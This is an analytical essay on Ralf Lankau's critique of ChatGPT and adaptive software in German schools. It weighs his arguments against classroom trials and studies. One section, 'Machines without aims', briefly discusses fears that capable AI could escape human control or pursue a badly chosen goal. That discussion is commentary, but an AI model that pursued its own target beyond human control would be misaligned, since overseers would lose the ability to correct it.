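# Ralf Lankau's critique of ChatGPT and other AI tools in schools

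## Who Ralf Lankau is and what he has said about AI since 2023

Ralf Lankau is a German graphic designer and art educator who taught media design at Offenburg University from 2002 to 2026 and who opposes the early use of screens in nurseries and schools. Since 2023 he has extended this criticism to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. He argues that such tools do more harm than good in a classroom. Teachers' magazines, a national newspaper and a political foundation have published his views, but German education policy has mostly taken the opposite position.

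According to Hochschule Offenburg's *Passionate Educator Enters (Un)Retirement* (30 July 2026), Lankau comes from Lübeck, studied classical philology, art history, German and cultural anthropology, and began teaching design in 1985, at the age of 24. He received his doctorate in 2014 with a Frankfurt thesis on design as a form of knowledge. He was a professor at Offenburg until his retirement began on 1 September 2026, though some English-language reports wrongly place him in Offenbach, a different town near Frankfurt. He plans to volunteer to promote reading among children and to work on other approaches to digital literacy.

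Lankau runs two projects, each with its own website. "futur iii" deals with digital technology and surveillance. "Die pädagogische Wende" (the pedagogical turn) is also the title of a book he edited in 2024 and his name for a programme he advocates, in which schools would build their work around teachers, dialogue and understanding instead of technology and measurement. He also sits on the board of the Society for Education and Knowledge (Gesellschaft für Bildung und Wissen), which publishes his work on its website. Much of his writing therefore appears in places he runs or helps to run.

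### Before ChatGPT

Most of Lankau's critique is older than the chatbots. On 14 October 2016, a commission of inquiry of the parliament of Hesse, a German state, held a hearing on digitalisation in schools. In his written statement, *Digitalisierung und schulische Bildung* (2016), Lankau warned of a permanent "back channel" (Rückkanal) through which software sends its users' data to the provider, down to each click and swipe. He recalled that schools had bought language laboratories and computer rooms at great expense and then hardly used them. He also complained that studies in favour of digital media lacked control groups of pupils learning the same material by traditional means. He granted that digital media can help adolescents and adults when designed for the purpose and used under supervision. A year later he published the book *Kein Mensch lernt digital* ("No human being learns digitally").

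In the same statement, Lankau attacks empirical education research. In his view, its researchers want to measure everything, and the field has crowded out pedagogy. This is in tension with the demand for control groups, because he wants better trials but doubts that trials capture what matters in school. The same tension appears in his later writing on AI.

His background explains some of this. He told the Hessian commission that he had produced printed matter digitally since 1988 and websites since 1995, so he knows from practice how a designer steers a user's attention. His research fields are media design, media education and media ethics. He is not a computer scientist and does not run classroom experiments, and he relies on other people's work for both.

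### Two kinds of software

When Lankau writes "AI" he may mean either of two quite different things, sometimes within a page.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that works like a huge formula with adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The Rhine flows into the", it computes a probability for every fragment of text that might follow, with "North" scoring high and "soup" very low. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Further training, in which the developers reward some answers over others, gets the model to respond to questions and instructions. Because nobody writes the answers in advance, a chatbot can respond to almost any request, but it can also produce fluent text that is false.

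In a glossary at the end of *Human intelligence and autonomy instead of control by IT and AI* (2025), Lankau describes ChatGPT as a program for completing texts by statistical methods "on the basis of a database". He is right about the statistical methods, but "database" is misleading. Training produces a set of numbers that the model uses to generate text, and the model does not look its sentences up in a store of texts, though a provider can attach a search tool to it. Lankau also writes that every prompt and its answer enter the database for later queries, and that the systems make more errors the longer people use them. In ordinary use, a conversation does not change the model's numbers. A provider may keep the conversation and train a later model on it, which raises a real privacy question, but conversations do not by themselves make answers in later conversations worse.

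Adaptive learning software, which is older and narrower, chooses a pupil's next exercise based on their earlier answers. In its classic form, people write a stock of exercises with known solutions. A pupil who keeps adding denominators when adding fractions gets more practice with common denominators, while one who has understood them moves on. In *Wenn der Computer unterrichtet* (2024) ("When the computer teaches"), Lankau quotes the computer scientist Christoph Meinel's description of such software. Once a pupil has logged in, the system can assign every interaction to that pupil, compare it with the behaviour of everyone else who has ever logged in, and steer the next steps towards the learning goal. Meinel was recommending the software, arguing that it could find each child's weaknesses more exactly than a teacher in front of a class. Lankau takes the passage to show that the software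 works only if it identifies each pupil and records what they do.

Lankau's favourite comparison is between AI and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. He treats AI as a continuation of cybernetics, whose basic model is a feedback loop. Lankau's *IT in Schulen*, an undated essay for the Humanistische Union, a German civil-liberties association, explains the loop with a thermostat, which measures the temperature and opens or closes a valve when the reading departs from the set value. This is also a fair picture of adaptive software, with a test score in place of the temperature and the next exercise in place of the valve. It fits a plain chatbot less well, because the language model doesn't measure the pupil against a target unless someone builds such a function around it.

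Lankau likes to say that chatbots are nothing new, because people could already chat with Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza in 1966. But Eliza followed rules that Weizenbaum had written by hand, matching keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. Torsten Steinhoff, who works on the teaching of German at the University of Siegen, takes the opposite view. His *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschusses für Schule und Bildung* (2026), written for a hearing in the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, calls generative AI historically unprecedented because it has ended the human monopoly on producing and receiving language. On the engineering, Steinhoff is much closer to the truth. Lankau's point is valid only as a warning about users, who were quick to see a person in Eliza too.

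Schools have meanwhile begun to use something in between, assistants that they set up on AI platforms such as fobizz. Joscha Falck, a German blogger who also trains teachers, describes them in his post *KI-Lernbegleitung als Schulentwicklungsaufgabe* (2026). A standing instruction, the system prompt, determines when each assistant helps and how much. The assistant should leave the thinking to the pupil, whereas a general chatbot readily gives a finished solution when a pupil asks for one. Falck advises teachers against freely available chatbots for this reason, so he and Lankau agree on that narrower point.

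The type of tool matters for judging the critique. We can learn little about a program for practising fractions from a study of pupils who let ChatGPT write their homework, and the complaint that a program sets every learning path in advance does not apply to a chatbot.

### The statements, 2023 to 2026

Most readers first encountered Lankau's public statements on generative AI in a June 2023 interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national daily. On 17 November 2023, he and about 40 other academics made a political appeal to governments and the public for a moratorium on digitalisation in German nurseries and schools. This appeal is easy to confuse with the international open letter of March 2023, which Lankau often cites and whose signatories asked for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems.

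His most academic publication of the period, also from 2023, is an 18-page article in the education journal *Pädagogische Rundschau* on the art of teaching, digitalisation and regaining autonomy over one's thoughts and actions. The title borrows the line in which the sorcerer's apprentice says he cannot get rid of the spirits he summoned.

In 2024 Lankau wrote mainly for teachers. His own list of publications includes a two-part article of advice and opinion, "Wenn der Chatbot das Denken übernimmt" ("When the chatbot takes over thinking"), in the May/June issue of *Katholische Bildung*, the magazine of an association of Catholic women teachers. The second part is written as questions and answers. The list also includes an opinion piece in praise of pen and paper for the Swiss weekly *Weltwoche*, and a satirical column comparing the ministries' welcome for ChatGPT with an imagined plan to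 grow cannabis in school gardens.

*Wenn der Computer unterrichtet* followed in October 2024 in *Lehren & Lernen*, a journal for teachers in Baden-Württemberg. It is the most compact statement of Lankau's whole position. It is a professional article, since the journal's own editors decide what to accept and he presents no data of his own, though its bibliography and list of definitions make it look scholarly.

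Lankau's 2025 Fromm Forum essay, which includes a glossary, was for readers interested in the psychoanalyst and social critic Erich Fromm. It is longer than the teachers' article and repeats much of it, often nearly word for word. Both open with Isaac Asimov's short story "The Fun They Had", about a girl whose mechanical teacher breaks down, and both compare AI to a clock that does not know what time it is. In the essay, Lankau adds a survey of studies on distance learning during the pandemic and of governments, including Sweden's and Denmark's, that have pulled back from screens in schools. Much of that evidence concerns tablets, smartphones and closed schools rather than chatbots, and the essay is best read as cultural criticism with references.

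On 20 April 2026 he spoke at the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the party Die Linke. The talk survives as a set of about forty slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz oder natürliche Resilienz* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence or natural resilience"). The slides set out his demands in a few lines but are less useful as evidence. One slide, headed "UNESCO-Bericht 2023", has a sentence in quotation marks saying that current IT and AI plans for schools serve the providers' economic interests and not learning. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Fromm essay without quotation marks, as Lankau's own summary of what UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, had found. The slide links to his project's website, so the report itself is a better source for quoting UNESCO.

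Lankau's latest statement is from August 2026, shortly before his retirement began. *OECD bestimmt Unterrichtsinhalte zu KI* (2026), an opinion piece with a bibliography, appeared on bildung-wissen.eu, the site of the Society for Education and Knowledge. In it he attacks the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the PISA school tests. PISA is to cover AI skills from 2029, and the OECD has helped to write a framework for teaching them from primary school on. Lankau objects that whoever sets the test decides what schools teach, and he suggests that OECD might stand for "Organisation for Educational and Cognitive Desaster". He considers any use of AI tools in primary school irresponsible and advises against taking part in the tests.

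A magazine for Catholic teachers, a right-leaning Swiss weekly and a left-wing foundation have all carried much the same message from Lankau, which mixes a conservative idea of the teacher with a left-wing suspicion of corporations. The kinds of text he has published matter more than the outlets' politics when judging his claims. Apart from the 2023 journal article, they are professional articles, essays, opinion pieces and slides, and they nearly always rely on other people's evidence.

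### Who decides

Lankau mostly has to persuade state policymakers, because Germany's sixteen states run the schools. Each state has its own education ministry and curricula and employs most of its teachers, while the federal government mainly helps with money, for example for equipment. The state ministers coordinate their policies in a standing conference, but its agreements take effect in schools only when individual states act on them. North Rhine-Westphalia held its hearing on 4 February 2026 because the liberal party FDP had proposed an AI action plan for all schools in the state, titled "From chalk to AI".

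The ministers have since moved further from Lankau's position. bildungsklick's *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen* reports that they have added AI to their joint framework for education in the digital world. Pupils should understand AI, use it purposefully and creatively, judge its results critically and assess its opportunities and risks. News4teachers' *KI im Schulalltag* (2026), dated 28 October, describes the decision as very recent. Lankau also wants pupils to develop critical judgement, but he disagrees with the ministers about whether they learn it by using the tools.

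His case against the tools comes down to three arguments:

1. A machine cannot teach, because teaching is a dialogue between a teacher and a learner about a subject, and a computer understands nothing of what it displays.
2. Chatbots keep pupils from learning to think and write, because they take over the effort through which people learn both.
3. AI gives technology companies control over schools, because their products shape the lessons and collect data with which the companies can predict and influence pupils' behaviour.

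## His argument that a machine cannot teach

Lankau illustrates this argument with Isaac Asimov's story "The Fun They Had", set in 2157. A machine with a large screen gives eleven-year-old Margie lessons in a small classroom next to her bedroom. She writes her homework in a punch code she had to learn at six and puts it into a slot, and the machine calculates her mark at once. As Lankau retells it, Margie keeps giving the right answers in geography but getting lower marks, until her mother calls an inspector to repair the machine. Then a friend finds an old book about schools where children sat together and a human taught them, and Margie envies those children. Lankau believes schools have begun to resemble Margie's, with children sitting at screens and learning reduced to what software can mark automatically.

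His retelling changes an important detail by making the machine miscount. In Asimov's original, Margie really is getting worse at geography, because that part of the machine runs too fast for her, and the inspector slows it down to the level of an average ten-year-old. The machine marks correctly but teaches badly, and it takes an adult to notice. This version would have supported Lankau's case better. At the end, though, Margie longs for the company of other children, so the story is a better argument against teaching children alone than against teaching them with machines.

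### From cybernetics to the classroom

Lankau's argument starts with the Macy Conferences, where researchers from many fields met between 1946 and 1953 to look for one science that would describe both brains and computers. Wiener named this science cybernetics. According to Lankau, it assumed that mathematical models can describe people and communities as if they were machines, and can therefore help to control them. In his view, AI is the same project under a different name, which its founders chose in 1956 because it attracted sponsors more easily. He concludes that such technology is unsuitable for schools, because a school is a community and nobody should control it like a machine.

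Lankau is partly right to trace AI back to cybernetics. Warren McCulloch, who took part in the conferences, had helped to devise the mathematical model of a nerve cell from which today's neural networks descend. But John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that he had wanted to escape the association with cybernetics. In any case, a tool's origins do not determine what it does. The internet grew out of a military research network, but that history gives a school very little help in deciding whether to use it.

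Lankau's argument is stronger on the history of teaching machines. In his teachers' article, he recalls the psychologist Sidney Pressey, who complained in 1926 that education was the least efficient enterprise imaginable, and B. F. Skinner, the pioneer of programmed learning. Many maths programs in schools still follow Skinner's pattern of small steps, each followed by an immediate check.

Lankau next argues that computers calculate without understanding. Human language follows rules, so a machine can imitate it and produce texts that look as if a person had written them. He compares the machine to a clock, which can run exactly without knowing what time it is, or even what time is.

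Teaching, by contrast, needs understanding on both sides. Lankau bases this on the pedagogical triangle, a model whose corners are the teacher, the learner and the subject matter. In his version, the two people must be present and facing each other. Books and computers may help, as long as the teacher decides when. His ideal lesson is a Socratic conversation, in which the teacher asks questions and the pupils find the answers themselves, put them into their own words and defend them. If a school removes the teacher, only "media-based instruction" remains. Lankau concedes that people can learn that way, especially if they are advanced and disciplined, but he does not call it teaching.

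Much of this argument is true by definition. If teaching requires two people facing each other, no machine can teach, however good it becomes, and no experiment could show otherwise. Even a brilliant book could not teach under this definition. To say anything about what schools should buy, Lankau must also claim that pupils learn less, or learn the wrong things, from a machine.

As evidence, Lankau cites a study of well-equipped Dutch schools during the pandemic, whose pupils fell behind by about as much as the length of the closures would suggest. However, human teachers ran that distance learning, so the study is more relevant to the effects of distance than to whether a machine can teach.

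Books are a harder problem for Lankau's argument, because they don't understand anything either, yet he wants children to read more of them. He answers that readers decide what to read and skip, whereas digital applications prescribe the content, the path and the exercises. The strength of this answer depends largely on whether he describes the software correctly.

### How far his description of the software is right

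In the same article, Lankau writes that computers know only "right" or "wrong" and can do only what someone has stored as a concrete instruction. His essay *Die ich rief, die Geister, werd ich nun nicht los*, which shares its title with his 2023 journal article, repeats this claim and adds that a computer can neither reflect nor decide for itself.

This description fits an automatically marked exercise, in which a program compares the pupil's answer with a stored solution, but it fits a language model poorly. A chip does store everything as zeros and ones, but these encode numbers, which can represent probabilities such as a 30 per cent chance of rain. Programmers write explicit instructions for the model's arithmetic and training, but they don't write rules for explaining photosynthesis to a ten-year-old.

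Lankau partly recognizes this. His glossary describes GPT as a model trained on large amounts of text, and later in the essay about the spirits he calls chatbots "stochastic parrots" that repeat whatever is statistically possible. He also complains that not even experts know what these systems are doing, or why. That complaint is largely fair, but it would make little sense if someone had written down every step in advance.

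Lankau claims that every prompt enters a database for later queries, but he confuses the model with the provider's records. Ordinary use does not change the model. Within a conversation, however, the program sends the earlier messages to the model again each time, so a pupil's mistake in the first message can affect the tenth answer. Some chatbots also keep notes on a user for future conversations.

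A trial of Google's chatbot Gemini in Sierra Leone illustrates the difference. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the researchers recorded all 113,344 messages between the pupils and the chatbot, and analysed them after software removed personal details. The pupils' words did reach the provider, as Lankau fears. But the model changed because Google released a new version on 18 November 2025, so the pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three.

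Lankau offers no measurements for his claim that the systems produce more errors the longer people use them. A model's answers can get worse as one conversation becomes very long, and a developer who carelessly trains a new model on the output of older ones may end up with a worse model. But neither problem means that models generally get worse with use, and the models companies have released since 2023 are far more accurate than the first ChatGPT.

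The most important point for teaching is Lankau's argument that software of this kind sets the goal and the route in advance, and that "individualisation" only changes the number of steps in between. This is a good criticism of much adaptive learning software, which seems to be what he usually has in mind. In *IT in Schulen*, he describes programs that evaluate pupils' behaviour to adapt the content, with added AI "learning companions" that are eventually meant to replace missing teachers.

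The economists Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe the older software in much the same way in *One Click Away*. It can tell pupils that an answer is wrong and show them a prewritten hint, but it cannot talk with them about why. A language model can have that conversation. If a pupil writes that 1.5 hours is 1 hour and 50 minutes, a chatbot can ask how many minutes there are in half an hour, and if the pupil objects, it can try another explanation. Lankau's claim that "you can't have a discussion with a machine" was reasonable for Margie's teacher, but it is out of date as a description of what pupils can now do with a chatbot.

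Schools can also buy both kinds of software in one product. Khan Academy, an American learning platform, uses pupils' test scores to place them on a path through its exercises. It also offers an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a chat window beside the exercises. Lankau's criticism applies to the way the platform sets a pupil's path, but not to Khanmigo.

### Whether pupils can learn from it

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models understand anything. The comparison with a clock does not settle this, because people cannot ask a clock to explain itself, as they can a chatbot. Even if Lankau is right that language models understand nothing, pupils may still learn from them, just as people learn the time from clocks. Researchers can test this by giving a chatbot to some pupils and not to others. Two randomised trials published in 2026 did this in schools, with rather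 different results.

The more favourable result comes from Sierra Leone, where Google and Fab AI ran a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half of the classes, chosen by lot within each school and year group, used Gemini's "Guided Learning" mode, which is meant to lead pupils towards an answer, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other half had their usual lessons. All the teachers received the same training. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device, led a class discussion and then summed up.

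An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60 per cent of it. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 pupils took part in the final round and 1,423 had results from both rounds (the balanced panel).

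Google was testing its own product, though it registered its analysis plan in advance. A more serious limitation is that the Gemini classes also got devices, work in pairs and a new lesson structure, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Google and Fab AI themselves write that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so a German class may have less to gain.

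The Tennessee trial was longer and had a more modest result. Oreopoulos and Low worked with 18 middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups. Weaker pupils in those groups used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions, while those in the other groups kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included maths software without a chatbot. The program raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

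Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers the figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Khan founded the platform but had no part in the study. Even the higher figure is little evidence that the AI tutor helped, because Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without it.

The likely reason is that the pupils hardly talked to Khanmigo. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested question. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program, in which pupils averaged about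 two minutes a week in one district and about five in another, instead of the expected hour.

Khanmigo was built to behave rather like Lankau's Socrates, withholding the answer and asking guiding questions, and most pupils ignored it. This supports his argument better than anything he says about zeros and ones. A chat window is much easier to ignore than a teacher who is looking at you and waiting for an answer. In Sierra Leone, where teachers organised the whole lesson around the chatbot, 76 per cent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2 per cent gave a direct solution, and the pupils kept working. The teachers may explain the difference, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to prove it.

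Access to a chatbot can also harm learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

So pupils can learn in lessons that use a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot understands anything, but access to one does not guarantee that they will. A teacher stayed in the room in both of the 2026 trials. Neither trial tested anything like Margie's classroom, so they do not show that a school could do without teachers.

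Lankau could rightly reply that a maths test misses what he cares about most, such as maturity and a sense of community. Eight weeks of maths can't show much about either. But he also cites falling scores in PISA and in German national tests as a reason to doubt the technology in schools, so it would be inconsistent for him to dismiss test scores when they rise.

### Who gains most

Lankau writes that learning independently with media requires prior knowledge, judgement and discipline, which schools cannot take for granted in children. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI found that pupils who started out stronger in maths gained more, which fits his argument closely. For each additional standard deviation of prior skill, the benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations. Combined with the average effect, this implies a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who began one standard deviation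 above the average, and only about 0.06 for one who began one below.

On a slide from April 2026, Lankau put the heading "genAI: prevention of learning and Matthew principle". The principle is named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that whoever has will be given more, and whoever has not will lose even what they have. The slide contains no argument or data. The trial's figures support the first half of the verse but not the second, since the weaker pupils gained little but did no worse than they would have otherwise.

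Google and Fab AI call this a common pattern with new educational technology and suspect that a lack of motivation, reading skills and digital skills holds weaker pupils back. Lankau's explanation is similar. All the pupils in the Tennessee program were struggling with maths. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for any pupil keen to use it well, but that most pupils did not use it that way.

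ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Tutoren* (2025), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, argues instead that AI tutors could make education fairer by giving targeted support to children from poorer or less educated families, provided that the teaching concept, equipment and data protection are right. This may yet happen, and poor children are not necessarily weak pupils. But the briefing describes what well-designed tutors could do, whereas the gap in Sierra Leone has been measured. On present evidence, a school that buys an AI tutor mainly to help its weakest pupils will probably be disappointed unless teachers give those pupils extra help with it.

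### Machines without aims

Lankau also uses the clock to dismiss the fear that machines will take over. Machines have no consciousness, intentions or goals, he argues, so such talk is "science fiction", and we should worry about what people do with them. In the essay about the spirits, he adds that these fantasies distract from the business interests behind AI. Yet he also appeals to the experts who warned about AI in 2023, citing the open letter of March and the statement of May that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His 2026 slides reproduce the May statement.

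The two positions are consistent only if the experts were warning about human misuse, as some of them were. But one question in the open letter is whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace us, which is what Lankau calls science fiction. He cites the experts' warning but rejects one of their main reasons for it.

Even a machine without a will can do harm when no one misuses it. A thermostat with a faulty sensor, for example, can overheat a room. A far more capable system could do harm in a similar way by pursuing a badly chosen target, and many of the people who fear losing control of AI have something like this in mind. Lankau thinks of AI as a descendant of the thermostat, so he in particular should be able to take that fear seriously.

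## His argument that chatbots stop pupils from learning to think and write

A pupil learns very little from an essay that a chatbot wrote for them, however good it is, and few of Lankau's critics would deny this. Lankau goes further by claiming that chatbots make pupils dependent and eventually indifferent to learning.

### From the prompt to the habit

In his 2023 journal article, Lankau begins by distinguishing chatbots from search engines. A search engine returns a list of links, which the user still has to open and compare, whereas a chatbot returns the finished product. Users therefore leave the thinking, research and wording to the chatbot, and can even have it adjust the text to a pupil's age. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading". Lankau admits that the programs can do an impressive range of things, but he objects that teaching was once meant to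 get people to think for themselves, so schools are the wrong place to spare them that effort.

In the Fromm essay, Lankau thinks every piece of work, whether an essay, a composition or a drawing, should begin with the play of imagination, which a pupil who types a prompt skips. He compares the chatbot to a kaleidoscope, which shows a different arbitrary pattern at every turn. He argues that pupils learn nothing from obtaining such a text except how to function like a machine that orders text X for subject Y.

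Lankau believes that the convenience of bots trains young people to be lazy. He calls laziness a well-known human trait that is unfortunately not much help in learning. Pupils also get used to trusting the answers, although they cannot understand or question the system that produced them.

The kaleidoscope is a poor comparison because the user largely determines what an answer is about, although chance does affect its wording. Stoppe (2023), in *Sprachmodelle im Schulunterricht*, a guide for teachers in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, shows ChatGPT explaining the Big Bang, then explaining it again for a fourth-grader, and then giving a longer version that a fourth-grader could still follow. Lankau doesn't need the comparison, because a pupil who specified an essay precisely and got an excellent one would still have missed the practice of writing it.

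Lankau makes a better argument in the 2023 article. He expects that people will write much less text and code themselves and will instruct bots instead, and that doing this well will require a large vocabulary and the ability to express themselves precisely and logically. He therefore recommends languages, philosophy, mathematics and music over today's programming languages. This gives pupils a reason to learn to write even if machines end up producing most texts. But it is hard to reconcile with his later claim that prompting teaches pupils to function like machines, because if a good prompt requires a command of language, writing one must exercise some of it.

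Lankau's two-part article for Catholic teachers, *KI im Unterricht* (2024), is about chatbots that take over thinking. He begins by arguing that pupils must still learn for themselves and that the effort is worth it. His interview with Uwe Ebbinghaus in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* has a headline calling ChatGPT in school a waste of time. That is a milder charge than preventing learning, because wasting time may leave a pupil no worse off. Stoppe cites the interview in support of using such tools thoughtfully, then recommends ChatGPT as a writing tool and learning partner.

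### Böhme's warning about motivation

Lankau takes another argument from the teacher Gottfried Böhme, whose article "ChatGPT breaks the school's backbone" appeared in the same newspaper in September 2023. Lankau quotes Böhme at length in both the teachers' article and the Fromm essay.

Böhme argues that schools motivate pupils by recognising what they achieve, and that a chatbot lets pupils get this recognition without earning it. They can fool their teachers for a while, but he predicts that they will soon "no longer know why learning should be worthwhile at all". His views were also quoted outside Lankau's writing. At a December 2023 event of the Ethikrat (2023), Germany's national ethics council, a speaker cited his view that chatbots mark a far bigger break than the invention of the pocket calculator.

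Böhme treats two problems as one, though they need different remedies. The first is cheating, which stops marks from reflecting effort. Schools can largely fix this by having pupils write in class or explain what they have handed in. The second is that even an honest pupil may wonder why anyone should learn to write when a machine can do it. Supervised exams don't show why writing is worth learning, but Lankau offers at least part of a reason when he points out that people need language to instruct the bots.

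Lankau is also an odd ally for Böhme here, because he wants pupils to learn out of curiosity and conviction and dislikes constant testing. If pupils stop working as soon as a machine can earn their marks, they were working for the marks, and Lankau ought to think something was wrong long before ChatGPT.

Neither man offers data on motivation. One of Lankau's slides from April 2026 links to a survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, in which just under a quarter of pupils did homework with AI. Middendorf (2025), in *Der didaktische Minderwert und der didaktische Mehrwert von KI*, reviews several such surveys and finds a similar share, though he suspects that some pupils did not admit to using it. In one of them, about half of those aged 12 to 17 used AI mainly to look things up or to have terms explained. Teachers mostly expected AI to harm creativity, writing and critical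 thinking, so many in his profession share Lankau's concerns. But these surveys cover only use and expectations, not whether pupils have lost interest in learning.

### Evidence from before ChatGPT

Most of the evidence that Lankau does cite is older than the technology he criticises.

Lankau relies heavily on evidence from the pandemic school closures. Besides the Dutch study, he quotes a Frankfurt research group's conclusion that distance learning was as effective as the summer holidays, and cites research in which pupils from disadvantaged families fell further behind. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and those pupils had lost their classroom, classmates and much of their teachers' attention all at once. A pupil doing homework with a chatbot is in a similar position to children who had to work alone at a screen, so the closures give a reason to worry, but this evidence can't show whether the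 chatbot makes the pupil's position better or worse.

His second piece of evidence is a 2023 statement by the Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, on a national strategy for digital technology in schools. On his slides, Lankau quotes the institute as saying that the Swedish education agency had no scientific basis for expecting positive effects, and that research had shown large negative effects on pupils' knowledge. After the statement, Sweden's government dropped its plan to make digital devices compulsory in preschools. The institute's opinion deserves weight in a debate about tablets for small children, but it is an expert comment on digitalisation in general and does not report an experiment with a chatbot. This matters because a pupil who has ChatGPT write an essay skips the writing even if they print the essay and read it on paper.

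The falling test scores that Lankau cites come from the 2022 PISA tests of 15-year-olds and the IQB-Bildungstrend 2021, which tested German fourth-graders in German and mathematics. Lankau adds that fewer and fewer children reach even the minimum standards in reading, writing, listening and arithmetic. German pupils took both tests before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot have lowered their scores.

PISA scores are weak evidence even against older technology. Lankau writes that results rose only briefly after the first test in 2000 and have fallen consistently since. But Germany's average in reading rose from 484 points in 2000 to 509 in 2015, then fell to 480 in 2022. Schools were buying computers during both the rise and the fall. The pandemic and changes in who attends German schools also affected the later results, and a national average does not show how much each cause contributed. Later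 rounds will include pupils who use chatbots, but their averages will have the same weakness.

### Experiments with chatbots

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in the journal *PNAS*, is better evidence for Lankau's argument, though the Fromm essay does not cite it. The researchers worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher went over the topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without aids.

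During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. Another could also use GPT-4 in a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used a version of the same model that the researchers had instructed to give hints but not the answer. They had also given it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

| Condition | Practice score compared with notes and textbook | Exam score compared with notes and textbook |
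|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127 per cent higher | no significant difference |

The unrestricted group closely matches what Lankau describes. Its pupils often asked for the answer, and they didn't notice that they had learned less, which fits his warning about misplaced trust. The chatbot's answers were right only about half the time, so copying was a bad strategy even in practice. A pupil who copies a correct solution from a more accurate model still hasn't worked it out.

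Each exam in the experiment came directly after practice, so the researchers measured what pupils had failed to learn in that session. They could not see whether pupils became dependent on chatbots over months or years, which is the last step in Lankau's argument. The experiment also tested maths, whereas Lankau worries most about language.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 adults from universities around Boston write short essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and the group without tools showed the strongest. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two in each of the other groups.

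Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written without tools from the start. The researchers called this "cognitive debt", which newspapers soon reported as brain damage. But only nine people switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, and the people they were compared with had already practised writing unaided three times. Weaker connectivity during a task may also just mean that the task was easier.

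The failure to quote is more telling, because it is hard to learn much about forming sentences without doing it oneself. The study supports Lankau's claim that people engage less with a text when a chatbot produces it. But the participants were adults who could already write, so the study cannot show how a twelve-year-old's writing develops over a school year.

### Whether it depends on how pupils use it

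The main reply to Lankau is that a chatbot can either replace a pupil's work or add to it. Middendorf develops this distinction from research on good teaching, which requires both tasks that make pupils think and support that helps them carry on. He considers any use of AI harmful if it replaces the effort the teacher wanted the pupil to make. The obvious example is having a chatbot write homework or a class presentation, and here he agrees with Lankau completely.

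He approves of uses that extend what pupils have done themselves. A pupil might write a text, ask the chatbot for comments, and then decide which of them are right. The tool may also take over routine work, such as finding sources or drawing a chart from data the pupil has collected. But if the lesson is about drawing charts, the pupil should draw the chart, because whether a use is harmful depends on what the task is meant to teach.

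This rule is more useful than Lankau's general suspicion because a teacher can apply it to a particular exercise. It also explains why offloading is often harmless. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates, whom Lankau admires, uses a story to warn that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks on a page instead of their memory. Writing probably did weaken people's ability to memorise long poems, and most would accept that loss in return for writing. Schools have to decide which abilities they are not willing to lose, and forming an argument in one's own words is surely one of them.

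Middendorf thinks a general chatbot can give useful prompts for thought, but he doesn't expect it to diagnose precisely what a pupil still has to learn. His distinction is hard to keep to in practice, because the teacher makes it but the pupil has to follow it alone at home. Lankau's remarks about convenience are most persuasive here, since a tired fifteen-year-old with an essay due the next morning is unlikely to ask whether a prompt is complementary.

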